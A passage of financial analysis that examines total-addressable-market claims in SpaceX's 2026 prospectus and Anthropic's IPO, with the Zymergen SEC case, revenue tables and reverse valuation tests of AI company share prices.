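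Companies have kept spending more despite these results. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated in *The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (2025) that companies spent $37 billion on generative AI in 2025, up from $11.5 billion in 2024 and $1.7 billion in 2023. These estimates are uncertain, and Menlo originally put the 2024 figure at $13.8 billion. Spending would have to grow about 33% a year from 2025 to reach $155 billion in 2030, the amount Bank of America expects for agents alone. That is far below the recent growth rate and would be easy to achieve if most buyers renewed. But if 70% of each year's spending came from customers who then left, sellers would need more than $110 billion of new business in 2030 to reach the same total.

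## SpaceX: the $28.5 trillion estimate in its 2026 prospectus

SpaceX launches rockets and runs the Starlink satellite internet service. In May 2026, while preparing to go public, it put its TAM at $28.5 trillion. Space made up $370 billion of that and AI $26.5 trillion. The AI figure included $22.7 trillion for "enterprise applications", software that does office work or helps people do it. That is more than Bank of America's estimate of the total pay of the world's knowledge workers.

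SpaceX entered this market in February 2026 by taking over xAI, which develops the Grok AI models and owns the social network X. By May it was marketing itself to investors as an AI company, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Joins Battle for Control of $26.5 Trillion AI Market* (2026). In 2025, SpaceX's AI businesses, including advertising on X, brought in $3.2 billion of its $18.7 billion revenue and made an operating loss of $6.4 billion. Wang and Seetharaman reported that SpaceX was aiming for a valuation of roughly $1.75 trillion, about 94 times its total 2025 revenue.

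### Seven markets added together

SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1* (2026), the version of the prospectus filed on 3 June, explains how the company estimated each part.

| Market | Amount | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Space | $370 billion | A research firm's total for 2025, without satellite communications |
| Starlink broadband | $870 billion | 1.8 billion households at $31 a month, plus businesses and governments |
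| Starlink mobile | $740 billion | 8 billion devices at $8 a month |
| AI computing | $2.4 trillion | 104 million chips at $3.33 an hour |
| AI subscriptions | $760 billion | 5.5 billion people at $12 a month |
| Digital advertising | $600 billion | World spending in 2025 |
| Enterprise applications | $22.7 trillion | An outside estimate of the "digital economy" in 2026 |

The amounts are rounded, so they add up to slightly less than $28.5 trillion. SpaceX says it left China and Russia out of its global estimates. It also left out mining asteroids, carrying passengers to Mars and several other businesses it hopes to start.

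Four of the seven are ordinary bottom-up estimates, but some of their prices are hard to believe. SpaceX assumes that people in lower-middle-income countries would pay $8 a month each for an AI subscription. In the same filing, it assumes that they pay $2 a month each for mobile service and $9 a month per household for broadband. A family of four, all aged ten or over, would therefore spend $32 a month on AI and $9 on broadband.

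SpaceX calls its information about market size "inherently uncertain and imprecise", tells investors not to rely on it unduly, and warns in a risk factor that the estimates may prove inaccurate. These warnings are general, so a reader who wants to know what is wrong with the largest estimate has to look at how SpaceX calculated it.

### Where the $22.7 trillion comes from

*SpaceX's $28,500,000,000,000 TAM*, a reconstruction of the estimate by Cape Fear Advisors, traces the $22.7 trillion to the Digital Cooperation Organization (DCO), an intergovernmental body that publishes an estimate of the size of the world's digital economy. The DCO was founded in 2020, and its first members included Saudi Arabia and Pakistan.

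The prospectus supports this reconstruction. In its section on enterprise applications, SpaceX cites the DCO's forecast that the digital economy will reach about $22.7 trillion in 2026 and describes this as an opportunity it is well placed to pursue. SpaceX never says outright that it used the DCO's total as its own market estimate, but the two figures are identical, and the section contains no other calculation that could produce the number.

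The DCO's definition of the digital economy covers activity that is "reliant on, significantly enhanced, or enabled by digital technologies". That includes a great deal of activity by companies that use software but don't sell it.

Suppose an online shoe shop has sales of $100 million a year. It pays $60 million to shoe manufacturers, $15 million for delivery and other services, and $2 million for software. It pays its staff $15 million and keeps $8 million as profit. The shop's contribution to GDP is roughly what remains after paying its suppliers, or $23 million. All $23 million could count as part of the digital economy, because the shop couldn't operate without the internet.

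A company selling AI to the shop can compete for the $2 million software budget. If its agents can do employees' work, it can also compete for some of the $15 million in pay. It can't expect to collect the shop's profit or the money the shop spends on shoes. Counting the shop's $23 million contribution to GDP as a software market would give a figure more than 11 times what the shop now spends on software.

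Cape Fear Advisors describes the DCO's total as a contribution to GDP, but says it includes the full value of goods sold through Amazon. These descriptions conflict, because a retailer's contribution to GDP excludes the cost of the goods. If the DCO did count full sales, the shoe shop's figure would be $100 million, and the DCO's total would be even further from a software budget.

By using the DCO's figure, SpaceX also probably counts some of that $4 trillion twice. The DCO includes digital connectivity and cloud services in the digital economy, and SpaceX adds separate amounts for Starlink and AI computing. SpaceX says its estimates exclude China and Russia, but it doesn't mention subtracting them from the DCO's figure.

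Actual spending on software is far smaller. Cape Fear Advisors quotes Gartner and IDC forecasts of $1.1 trillion to $1.4 trillion for the enterprise software market in 2030. Those forecasts look low, since Gartner expects the world to spend $1.46 trillion on all software in 2026, though the definitions may differ. Even $1.46 trillion is less than a fifteenth of SpaceX's figure. If SpaceX had used $1.46 trillion instead, its total TAM would have been a little over $7 trillion.

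A software budget may be too narrow a measure for what SpaceX wants to sell. With the carmaker Tesla it is developing Macrohard, a system of agents meant to carry out whole business processes, and Sequoia's argument for counting labour spending would apply to a product like that. But SpaceX would still need to estimate how much of the work its agents could do and what customers would pay. Suppose agents did half of the work in Bank of America's $18.6 trillion wage pool, at 30% of its present cost, the top of the range BCG used for Google Cloud:

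$18.6 trillion × 0.5 × 0.3 = $2.8 trillion

These generous assumptions give about an eighth of SpaceX's $22.7 trillion figure. To reach the full figure from that wage pool, customers would have to give AI all the work and pay 22% more for it than they now pay people.

### A missing year and a price from 2025

SpaceX doesn't give a year for its $28.5 trillion estimate. The total combines advertising spending from 2025, a digital economy forecast for 2026 and demand for computing in 2030, so nobody can test it the way they can test Gartner's 2022 prediction for customer service in 2026.

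Mixing figures from different years can make a total too small or too large. The DCO expects the digital economy to grow three times as fast as world GDP in 2026. If that meant 9% a year until 2030, the $22.7 trillion would become $32 trillion, and an estimate using only 2030 figures would be higher than SpaceX's. An estimate using only 2026 figures would be lower than SpaceX's, because it would use today's demand for AI computing instead of the demand expected in 2030.

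The computing estimate has a further problem, which is that it applies an old price to a future quantity. SpaceX starts from a forecast, which it attributes to the research organisation RAND, that the world's data centres will need 235 gigawatts of power in 2030. It assumes that AI uses 70% of this. It then allows for cooling and other overheads by dividing by 1.2, and divides by the 1.3 kilowatts that one Nvidia H100 chip uses. This gives about 104 million chips, each rented out for 80% of the 8,760 hours in a year:

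104 million × 8,760 × 0.8 × $3.33 = $2.4 trillion

The $3.33 was the median hourly rent for such a chip in 2025. According to Cape Fear Advisors, the report from which SpaceX took this price shows that the rent had been about $8 in early 2023. If it fell to $1.75 by 2030, as Cape Fear Advisors suggests it might, the market would be much smaller:

$2.4 trillion × ($1.75 ÷ $3.33) = $1.26 trillion

SpaceX does note that rents have varied with market conditions, but it doesn't show how a different rent would change the estimate.

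The lower figure may be wrong too. The rent for an H100 should fall as the chip ages, but data centres will have replaced most of these chips with better ones by 2030, and better chips cost more to rent. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month to use about 325,000 chips, after a cheaper first two months. That is about $5.27 per chip-hour, well above $3.33. SpaceX's data centres contain newer models than the H100, and the price includes storage and networking.

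Newer chips also often use more electricity, so 235 gigawatts would run fewer of them. A better estimate would project the rent earned per gigawatt, which depends on how much customers will pay for the computing a gigawatt can do. Falling H100 rents are only indirect evidence of that. The $1.26 trillion figure is most useful for showing that nearly half of the estimate depends on one price staying the same for five years.

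### The case for a very large figure

Stanford economist Ryan Cummings called SpaceX's estimate "farcical" in Axios' *SpaceX's galaxy math*. Axios compared the estimate with world GDP of nearly $111 trillion and said SpaceX was looking to capture about a quarter of the planet's economic activity. That comparison is a little unfair, because SpaceX didn't say it expected to win the whole market.

One defence is that such a figure expresses what a company is trying to become. Levine (2026), in *SpaceX Investors Can’t Complain*, joked that the upper limit for any company so far has been the GDP of the Earth, and that SpaceX has higher ambitions. Lichtenberg (2026), in *SpaceX IPO targets $28.5 trillion total addressable market*, expected analysts to question the number, but thought a company with rockets, satellite internet, a huge AI computing cluster and a social network could plausibly claim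 to compete in every major technology market.

SpaceX's history is better evidence for this view than the size of its plans. An investor who sized its market by rocket launches would have missed Starlink, which began serving customers in 2020. In 2025 SpaceX's connectivity business, which is mostly Starlink, had revenue of $11.4 billion, compared with $4.1 billion for its space business. Starlink's subscribers roughly doubled to 10.3 million in the year to March 2026.

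Small estimates have misled investors as well. Amazon's 1997 prospectus put the worldwide book market at $90 billion, according to Axios. The company went on to sell far more than books. Cape Fear Advisors estimates that its advertising business alone earned about $55 billion in 2025, more than half the size of that book market. An investor who treated $90 billion as the limit would have badly underestimated Amazon.

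The $90 billion may still have been a reasonable estimate of the book market. It was a poor guide to Amazon because the company later entered other markets, which nobody could have measured reliably in 1997. A claim that Amazon's market was all of retail would have looked better in hindsight, but any other online shop could have made the same claim, including those that later failed. A large estimate doesn't prove that a company will become large, either. WeWork, which rented out office space, put its market at $1.6 trillion in 2019 and then withdrew its plan to list.

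SpaceX could also have described its ambitions for office work without putting a number on them, as it did for the Moon. The prospectus describes a potentially enormous lunar economy but gives no TAM for it, because the timing, the rules and the pace of adoption are too uncertain. These are similarly uncertain for software that runs whole companies. Leaving out enterprise applications would have reduced the total to about $5.7 trillion, close to what Uber claimed for personal transport in 2019.

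### What the law requires

US securities law applies the same general rules to a TAM as to other statements made when selling shares. It doesn't prescribe a method for calculating a TAM or limit its size. Under section 17(a)(2) of the Securities Act of 1933, a seller may not obtain money through an untrue statement of a material fact, or by leaving out a fact needed to keep its other statements from misleading investors. Section 17(a)(3) prohibits business practices that would operate as a fraud on buyers. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces these rules, has to prove only that a company was negligent, not that it meant to deceive anyone.

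Companies usually present a TAM as an opinion, with phrases such as "we believe" or "we estimate". This gives them some protection from investor lawsuits. But in *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in the documents a company files to sell shares can still be misleading if the company leaves out facts about the opinion's basis that conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume.

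The SEC applied its rules to a market estimate in the case of Zymergen, a biotechnology company that raised about $530 million when it listed in April 2021. Its only product on the market, a film for electronic screens called Hyaline, hadn't yet earned any revenue. Zymergen said in its prospectus that the display market for Hyaline had been worth more than $1 billion in 2020. The SEC's *Order Instituting Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2024) describes how the company reached that figure.

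Zymergen's finance team had multiplied the size of several markets by an assumed price. More than 99% of the result came from two uses, rigid touch sensors and fingerprint readers under screens. Less than $10 million came from everything else, including the flexible screens for which Zymergen had designed the film, Hyaline. The sales team had already tried and failed to sell Hyaline for touch sensors and fingerprint readers, because customers found it too expensive, unnecessary or both.

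The finance team also assumed a price of $100 per square metre for those two uses, although the leading films sold for about $20. Correcting the price alone would have cut the $1 billion estimate to roughly $200 million. In early 2021, the sales team separately estimated the market at $42–100 million, using realistic prices and leaving out the two unsuitable markets. Zymergen had no reasonable process for reconciling the two estimates and published the larger one.

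The SEC found that the $1 billion estimate lacked a reasonable basis and that Zymergen knew or should have known this. It also found that the company had given analysts inflated revenue projections and called them "conservative". In August 2021 Zymergen announced that it expected no product revenue that year, and its shares fell by about 76%. The company filed for bankruptcy in 2023.

Zymergen settled in September 2024 without admitting or denying the findings, and agreed to a $30 million penalty. An SEC official quoted by Cooley PubCo (2024) said that early-stage companies raising money from the public must use "reasonable estimates of their market potential", and called Zymergen's claims "unsupported hype". Because of the settlement, no court decided at what point a market estimate breaks the law.

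SpaceX's estimate has some of the same faults. It includes a great deal of money that customers are unlikely to spend on the company's products, and it depends on prices they may not pay. But the legal position is quite different, because a weak estimate with disclosed sources is harder to attack as misleading than a plausible one with hidden contrary evidence. Zymergen's investors couldn't see that its own sales staff had rejected the assumptions. SpaceX named the DCO in its prospectus and quoted the definition of the digital economy, so a careful reader could find the problem, as Cape Fear Advisors did. There is also no public evidence that anyone at SpaceX had produced a much lower estimate.

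The SEC can also question an estimate before a company sells any shares. Its staff generally review every registration statement, the filing that contains the prospectus, and comment where a company could improve its disclosure, according to the National Law Review. On market size, they commonly ask a company to explain its sources and assumptions, or to state how much of the market its current products can serve. The comment letters stay confidential until at least 20 days after the listing.

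Dorothy Lund, a law professor at Columbia, told Axios that the SEC would in theory look closely at exaggerated claims but was very unlikely to do so in this case. The SEC has since released its correspondence with SpaceX, according to the newsletter Deep Quarry. The review didn't change the main number, $22.7 trillion, which appears in the version that Wang and Seetharaman described in April, in SpaceX's *S-1/A#1*, filed on 1 June, and in the amendment filed two days later.

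## Anthropic: a $30 trillion market and the revenue so far

Anthropic develops the Claude AI models and sells them largely to businesses. In August 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company would tell investors its potential market was worth more than $30 trillion a year. In November it listed its shares at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its revenue was $4.6 billion in all of 2025 and more than three times that in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

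### A press report and a prospectus

The $30 trillion figure came from people familiar with Anthropic's plans, not from Anthropic itself. Dina (2026) reports in *Uber said $6tn. SpaceX said $28.5tn. Anthropic says more* that they told the *Journal* the company had looked at all the work its models could complete. The figure is more than twelve times the combined revenue of the 191 technology companies in the S&P 1500 last year, which was $2.4 trillion.

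*Anthropic wants investors to believe its 'total addressable market'* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Fred Hickey, who writes an investment newsletter, calling the $30 trillion figure absurd because the entire American economy produces $32.5 trillion a year. Anthropic sells worldwide, which weakens the comparison. Alex Brunicki of the investment firm Backed VC defended the reasoning, saying that if Claude writes code from start to finish, its total addressable market is "essentially the labor market for that work output". But he expected professional investors to treat the number as a mission statement and forecast revenue from Anthropic's contracts and products instead.

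The prospectus that Anthropic published on 26 October contains a different number and a different claim. In a passage quoted in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), Anthropic says it believes that knowledge workers' labor "represented more than $40 trillion in economic value globally in 2025". A note on method defines this value as their wages. Anthropic says AI could make these people "meaningfully more productive", but it doesn't say it could collect their wages as revenue, and it doesn't narrow the total to a serviceable or obtainable market. The *Journal*'s sources may have been describing an earlier draft.

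The $40 trillion is therefore a total of wages, and readers have to work out for themselves how much AI sellers could earn from it. If AI made all of this work 20% more productive, the gain would be worth $8 trillion a year. At Bank of America's capture rate, sellers would receive a twelfth of that gain, or about $670 billion. At 30%, the top of BCG's range, they would receive $2.4 trillion.

The wage total itself looks high but possible. It is twice Bank of America's total, which covered only seven fields, and two-thirds of Mechanize's figure for all workers worldwide. Divided among the 1.69 billion knowledge workers in the Forrester estimate that UiPath cited, it comes to about $23,700 each.

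### Revenue up to September 2026

| Period | Revenue | Growth on the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Last quarter of 2024 | $0.2 billion | |
| All of 2025 | $4.6 billion | |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.8 billion | |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | about 144% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $16.9 billion | about 47% |

Anthropic's revenue was about $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, seven times its revenue for all of 2025. At the third quarter's pace, its annual revenue would be $68 billion, or about 0.17% of the $40 trillion.

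The slowdown matters because so much of the share price depends on growth. Anthropic added $6.8 billion of quarterly revenue in the second quarter but only $5.4 billion in the third, the first time on record that it added less than in the previous quarter. Damodaran (2026), in *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives*, attributes the slowdown to OpenAI winning market share, Anthropic running short of computing capacity, and some companies moving to cheaper open models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, adds that customers disliked several versions of Opus and that OpenAI's Astra was impressive. He thinks growth probably picked up again in the fourth quarter.

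These causes have different implications for the size of the market. A shortage of computing capacity means customers wanted more than Anthropic could sell. Sales lost to OpenAI leave the total market unchanged. Only the switch to cheaper models is a sign of price compression.

Anthropic reported a loss of about $80 billion for the first half of 2026, but $72 billion of this was an accounting charge on bonds that investors could convert into shares. Damodaran treats the remaining $8 billion or so as an operating loss. Mowshowitz considers the company profitable, citing a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion. Both consider the trend favourable. Computing, the largest expense, fell from more than 250% of quarterly revenue to 48%, and Anthropic's adjusted operating margin was 11% in the third quarter.

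### Forecasts that were too low

Anthropic's run-rate revenue was about $9 billion at the end of 2025. If it had then grown 3.2 times a year, the rate of Epoch AI's curve for OpenAI, it would have reached $18 billion by the end of July 2026. Anthropic's run rate had grown more than tenfold a year for three years, according to a report carried by Euronext, and continued tenfold growth would have brought it to about $34 billion. The actual figure was $65 billion, so even the higher estimate would have been too low by almost half.

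Forecasts made much closer to the event were also too low. The company projected second-quarter revenue of at least $10.9 billion and took in $11.6 billion. It also projected an operating profit of $559 million for that quarter, a margin of about 5%. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street* described that margin as thin for a company seeking a valuation of nearly $1 trillion. In the summer of 2025, according to Augment Pulse, the company had reportedly told investors not to expect a full year of profit before 2028. By July 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis was forecasting a profit of more than $1 billion for the third quarter. An 11% margin on $16.9 billion is almost $1.9 billion, though "adjusted" profit leaves out some costs.

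In *Anthropic grew from $1B to $30B in 15 months*, the venture investor Tomasz Tunguz overestimated Anthropic's past revenue and underestimated its future revenue. He inferred from a run rate of $30 billion that Anthropic had earned about $20 billion over the previous year. It had earned only about $9.4 billion in the fifteen months to March 2026, because revenue grew so fast that most months brought in much less than the latest one. He then estimated revenue of about $50 billion for the next twelve months, which Anthropic will pass in the nine months from July even if its sales stop growing.

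Extrapolating from past growth gave far too low a forecast in December and would have given one far too high in June, because the revenue figures contained no sign that growth was about to slow. Another quarter of 144% growth would have brought third-quarter revenue to $28 billion, two-thirds more than Anthropic earned.

### Coding came first

Much of the growth came from software work done with Claude Code, an agent that writes, tests and repairs code. *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, 2026) credits Claude Code with making Anthropic the clear winner in earning money from AI models. The agent attracted so many users that Anthropic ran short of computing power, according to *Anthropic’s leaked IPO prospectus details steep losses, rapid growth* (Nolan, 2026).

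Foundation Capital put the salaries of the world's software engineers and data scientists at nearly $1 trillion. Assuming that half of Anthropic's $68 billion in revenue pays for coding, employers are spending roughly 3.4% of that amount on Anthropic alone. Bank of America's two percentages for 2030 together imply spending equal to 0.8% of wages on all AI sellers combined. On this evidence, the bank's estimate was already much too low for programming four years before 2030.

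If employers spent the equivalent of 3.4% of wages on AI across all knowledge work, which pays $40 trillion a year, they would spend about $1.4 trillion annually. This figure is more useful than the $40 trillion because some customers already spend at that rate. But programming suits AI unusually well. Programmers work in text, try new tools readily, and can often find out whether a program works by running it, while legal opinions and hiring decisions have no such quick test.

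Charging by the token may help Anthropic in other work too. It bills many customers this way, and Anthropic (2026) found in its June report on how people use Claude that outputs of greater estimated value consume more tokens. The company therefore earns more from valuable work without negotiating over what the work is worth. This holds only while Anthropic can maintain its price per token, and a rival can charge less for the same tokens.

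The customer base has broadened. Two customers supplied nearly a quarter of revenue in 2025, but the five largest supplied only 21% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Sacra. More than 1,900 companies now spend over $1 million a year on Claude, up from fewer than a hundred a year earlier.

These customers may be less settled than they appear from the numbers. More than 80% of third-quarter revenue came from models released in the six months to September. Customers evidently switch to a better model within weeks or months of its release, which benefits Anthropic when that model is its own. Many of its largest customers have no long-term contract.

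### Working back from the share price

An investor can avoid choosing a TAM by starting from the price of the shares and calculating the revenue that would justify it. This is the reverse test. The investor decides what yearly return to demand, finds what the company must be worth at the end of the period, and works back through profit to revenue:

revenue needed = price × (1 + yearly return)^years ÷ (profit multiple × net margin)

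The profit multiple is what investors will pay for each dollar of yearly profit at the end. The net margin is the share of revenue left as profit after tax.

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each on 18 November, and they were due to begin trading the next day (Anthropic, 2026). The price was above the range the company had set and valued it at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). With extra shares and a private sale, it raised $119.5 billion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion*, 2026). Many investors had earlier expected a valuation of $2 trillion, so most published versions of the test use that figure.

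The economists Jared Bernstein and Ryan Cummings assumed a return of 10% a year until 2031, a multiple of 21.3 and a net margin of 23.7%. At the actual offering price their inputs give:

$1.5 trillion × 1.1⁵ ÷ (21.3 × 0.237) ≈ $479 billion

That is seven times Anthropic's present yearly pace. To get there it would have to grow by 48% a year for five years.

*The Fantastical Promises of a $2 Trillion IPO* (Bernstein and Cummings, 2026) gives a figure of $519 billion for a $2 trillion price, but the inputs in its footnote give about $638 billion. Leaving out tax gives $504 billion, so Bernstein and Cummings may have used the pre-tax margin. The lower figure weakens their case, though they point out that even $519 billion is $80 billion more than Google now earns and more than double what Meta earns.

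Damodaran ran a similar test in August, in slides titled *Change is easy, making money off change is difficult!*. He assumed a 30% after-tax margin and a 10% cost of capital, the return that investors require for the risk. Justifying a $2 trillion price would then take almost $1.2 trillion in revenue if the AI market matures in ten years, and close to $2 trillion if it takes fifteen, because investors require a larger total return when they wait longer.

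| Test | Price | Years | Revenue needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernstein and Cummings, as published | $2 trillion | 5 | $519 billion |
| Their inputs, recalculated | $2 trillion | 5 | $638 billion |
| Their inputs at the offering price | $1.5 trillion | 5 | $479 billion |
| Damodaran in August | $2 trillion | 10 | $1.2 trillion |
| Damodaran's test at the offering price | $1.5 trillion | 10 | $0.9 trillion |

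In June, when private investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion, PitchBook asked what the prospectus would have to show to justify that price. Rolfes (2026) concluded in *Anthropic*: "Quality confirmed. Price pending." Anthropic would need about $280 billion of revenue in 2030 to justify the valuation, based on Bernstein and Cummings's inputs.

Euronext's report says that the valuation at the offering depended on a nearer-term forecast of $190–200 billion in revenue for 2028. At $1.5 trillion, investors were paying a little under eight times that revenue. Alphabet and Meta trade at roughly the same multiple of their current revenue. Etzioni (2026), in *Etzioni on AI*, offers a calculator that estimates the valuation from 2028 revenue, profit margin and profit multiple. With revenue of $195 billion and a margin of 25%, a profit multiple of 30 gives $1.46 trillion and a multiple of 20 gives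 $975 billion.

After reading Anthropic's prospectus, Damodaran forecast the company's revenue and used that to value it at $1.48 trillion, almost exactly what investors later paid, according to 金融界's *“幼儿园小朋友”要冲万亿营收？* (2026). He assumed an operating margin of 27.5% and a cost of capital of 9.74%, and expected revenue to approach $1 trillion by 2036, which requires growth of about 31% a year for ten years. That revenue would equal two-thirds of what the world now spends on software. In 2014, by contrast, he had treated the world's spending on taxis as close to a limit for Uber.

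His range for 2036 revenue, from $200 billion to $1.5 trillion, reflects how little anyone knows. Phalippou (2026), in *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?*, objects to the whole exercise for this reason. He argues that the inputs matter far more than the mathematics, and that nobody can forecast the cash flows of a company whose main product barely existed a few years ago. This is a good objection to a precise valuation but a weaker one to the reverse test, which doesn't forecast anything and only converts a price into a revenue figure that people can debate.

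Cape Fear Advisors shows how much an investor's return depends on Anthropic's growth over the next year. Anthropic would earn about $82 billion next year if the third quarter's slowdown continues, and at least $193 billion at any of the growth rates Cape Fear measured from the filing. If Anthropic then grew as fast as Alphabet did in its best decade from a similar size, an investor who bought at a $2 trillion valuation would make 2.2–4.5% a year starting from $82 billion, less than the 5% on a government bond, and 11.4–13.9% starting from $193 billion. Buying at $1.5 trillion adds about three percentage points to each return, so even in the slower case the shares would match the bond or do somewhat better.

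### When investors price every company as a winner

One company's price can pass the reverse test even when the combined prices of all the companies in its industry fail it. Bradford Cornell and Damodaran described this problem in *The Big Market Delusion* (2020). When a large new market appears, founders and investors in each company overestimate its chance of winning. Each price looks reasonable by itself because each company can point to the same huge market, but the revenues needed to justify all the prices add up to more than the market can supply. Some of the companies must therefore earn less than their prices assume, even if the market becomes as large as everyone hoped.

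Nolan's August article cites the usual example, the late 1990s. In October 1999, investors valued 199 internet companies at $450 billion, about 21 times their combined sales of $21 billion, while the companies' losses totaled $6.2 billion. Anthropic's offering price valued it at about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, but unlike most of the 199, Anthropic is already large and roughly breaking even.

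The test can be run on the three companies that have asked for the highest prices. OpenAI's latest target is $1.25 trillion. SpaceX listed at close to $2 trillion, and half of that might be for AI, though this share is a guess. Adding Anthropic's $1.5 trillion gives $3.75 trillion. Damodaran's August test requires about 60 cents of yearly revenue in ten years for each dollar of price:

$3.75 trillion × 0.6 = $2.25 trillion

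IDC expected the world to spend $1.09 trillion on AI for knowledge work in 2030, less than half the revenue the three companies need to justify their prices. But they have until 2036, and BCG estimated the software market at about $3 trillion at full adoption. All three could justify their prices by winning three-quarters of that market between them. That would leave a quarter for Google, Microsoft, Meta, the Chinese developers and the sellers of finished work, not counting what those sellers pay the three companies for models.

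The sum for these three alone is therefore a stretch but possible. The case for a delusion is stronger across the whole industry. Damodaran put the combined price of all AI product and service companies at $5 trillion, which he thought was probably low, and assumed a 20% margin. To justify that price, the companies would need $5 trillion of revenue in ten years, two-thirds more than BCG's total.

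Revenue of $5 trillion would be 12.5% of Anthropic's $40 trillion figure for knowledge-work wages. If AI cost 30% as much as the people it replaced, it would have to do 42% of all knowledge work to earn that revenue. At Bank of America's price of one-twelfth as much, it would have to do 150%, so customers would need to buy a great deal of work that nobody does today. Some of the revenue would come from outside office work, such as advertising, and wages will be higher in ten years, but the total would still be hard to reach.

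The average outcomes of all the companies, added together, have to fit inside one market. This holds even if, as investors sometimes argue, only one or two companies need to win and each price already reflects the chance of failure. If Anthropic has a one-in-three chance of success and is worth nothing otherwise, it must earn three times what the test requires if it succeeds. On Damodaran's August figures, that would be $2.7 trillion a year.

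### Fixed costs and customers who can leave

Bernstein and Cummings are most persuasive on Anthropic's spending commitments. Anthropic has committed to buying $795 billion of computing over ten years, and it can't easily cancel $516 billion of this. The total averages about $80 billion a year, more than Anthropic's current annualized revenue. To keep computing at 48% of revenue, Anthropic would need average revenue of about $166 billion a year over the decade. Singh reports in *Is Anthropic Worth $1 Trillion—or $1.3 Trillion?* that the commitments have since risen to nearly $901 billion.

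Anthropic's customers have promised much less in return. If a better or cheaper model appears, they can switch to it while Anthropic keeps paying for data centres. In June, Fortune (2026) published an estimate that open models were pushing down the price of running AI by 30–50% a year. Bernstein and Cummings calculate that if Anthropic's revenue in 2031 were only half of what is required, or about what Meta earns now, its value would also halve. They acknowledge that they could be wrong and that AI may still transform the economy.

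The research firm New Constructs is harsher. Dina (2026), in *‘Most ridiculous IPO of 2026’*, reports that the firm thinks Anthropic may be worth only $144 billion, and that a $2 trillion price would require profits twice Nvidia's by 2035. Nvidia earned $120.1 billion in its last fiscal year (Fortune, 2026). At a 30% margin, earning twice that would take $800 billion of revenue, which is close to what Damodaran thinks is needed to justify the lower price that investors actually paid. New Constructs and Damodaran therefore disagree less about how much revenue the price requires than about whether Anthropic can reach it.

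Defenders can point to Mowshowitz's calculation that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion in cash before the offering. Anthropic was also turning customers away for lack of computing capacity, so the new commitments partly meet existing demand. If that demand faded, it could presumably rent out some of the capacity, as SpaceX does by renting chips to Anthropic. In a general slump, however, every AI company would be trying to do the same.

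The high price also looks less strange beside other fast-growing companies. In Tunguz's comparison, Anthropic was priced at 17 times its expected revenue for the next year, against 49 times for the software company Palantir, which was growing much more slowly. At the offering price, Cape Fear's two forecasts for next year imply a multiple between 8 and 18. Tunguz accepted that some discount was fair, because Anthropic needs much more capital and might turn out to be a utility with thin margins. Palantir may also be overpriced, which would weaken the comparison.

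The boldest argument for a very large market comes from Anthropic's economists. In their most extreme scenario for the United States, AI does nearly a third of the economy's work by 2030, GDP is 32% larger, and labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026). If GDP starts at $100, workers go from earning $60 to $59.40, while everyone else's income rises from $40 to $72.60. In the American economy, that $32.60 gain would be more than $10 trillion a year. AI companies would share it with chip makers, landlords and the businesses that use AI, but even a tenth of it would be over $1 trillion. The economists don't treat the scenario as a forecast, but an investor who gives it a one-in-five chance can still use it to justify a good part of Anthropic's price.

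### What the data centres have to earn

Data centres provide another reverse test, one that starts from the cost of the buildings and chips instead of the price of shares. In its *Technology Report 2025*, Bain estimated that meeting the demand for AI computing in 2030 would take about $500 billion of new investment a year. Cloud companies can usually sustain investment of about a quarter of their revenue:

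$500 billion ÷ 0.25 = $2 trillion a year

Bain estimated that even if companies moved all their on-premises computing to the cloud and reinvested their savings from using AI in areas such as sales and customer support, the available money would still fall about $800 billion short.

At their latest pace, Anthropic and OpenAI together have revenue of about $118 billion a year, or 6% of the required $2 trillion. Adding their sales to those of the cloud companies would count some revenue twice, because Anthropic and OpenAI pay much of what they earn to the owners of the data centres. Some of the required revenue will also come from businesses that never sell AI separately, such as an advertising company that uses it to choose which advertisements to show.

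The $2 trillion figure depends heavily on the one-to-four ratio of investment to revenue. If investors accepted investment equal to half of revenue, as they might during a few years of rapid building, $1 trillion would be enough. If chips wear out or become obsolete sooner than expected, their owners will need more revenue. Companies can also respond to weak revenue by building less, so a shortfall might lead to cancelled data centres before it led to losses. Anthropic is less free to cut back than the average builder because it has already signed contracts for most of a trillion dollars of computing.
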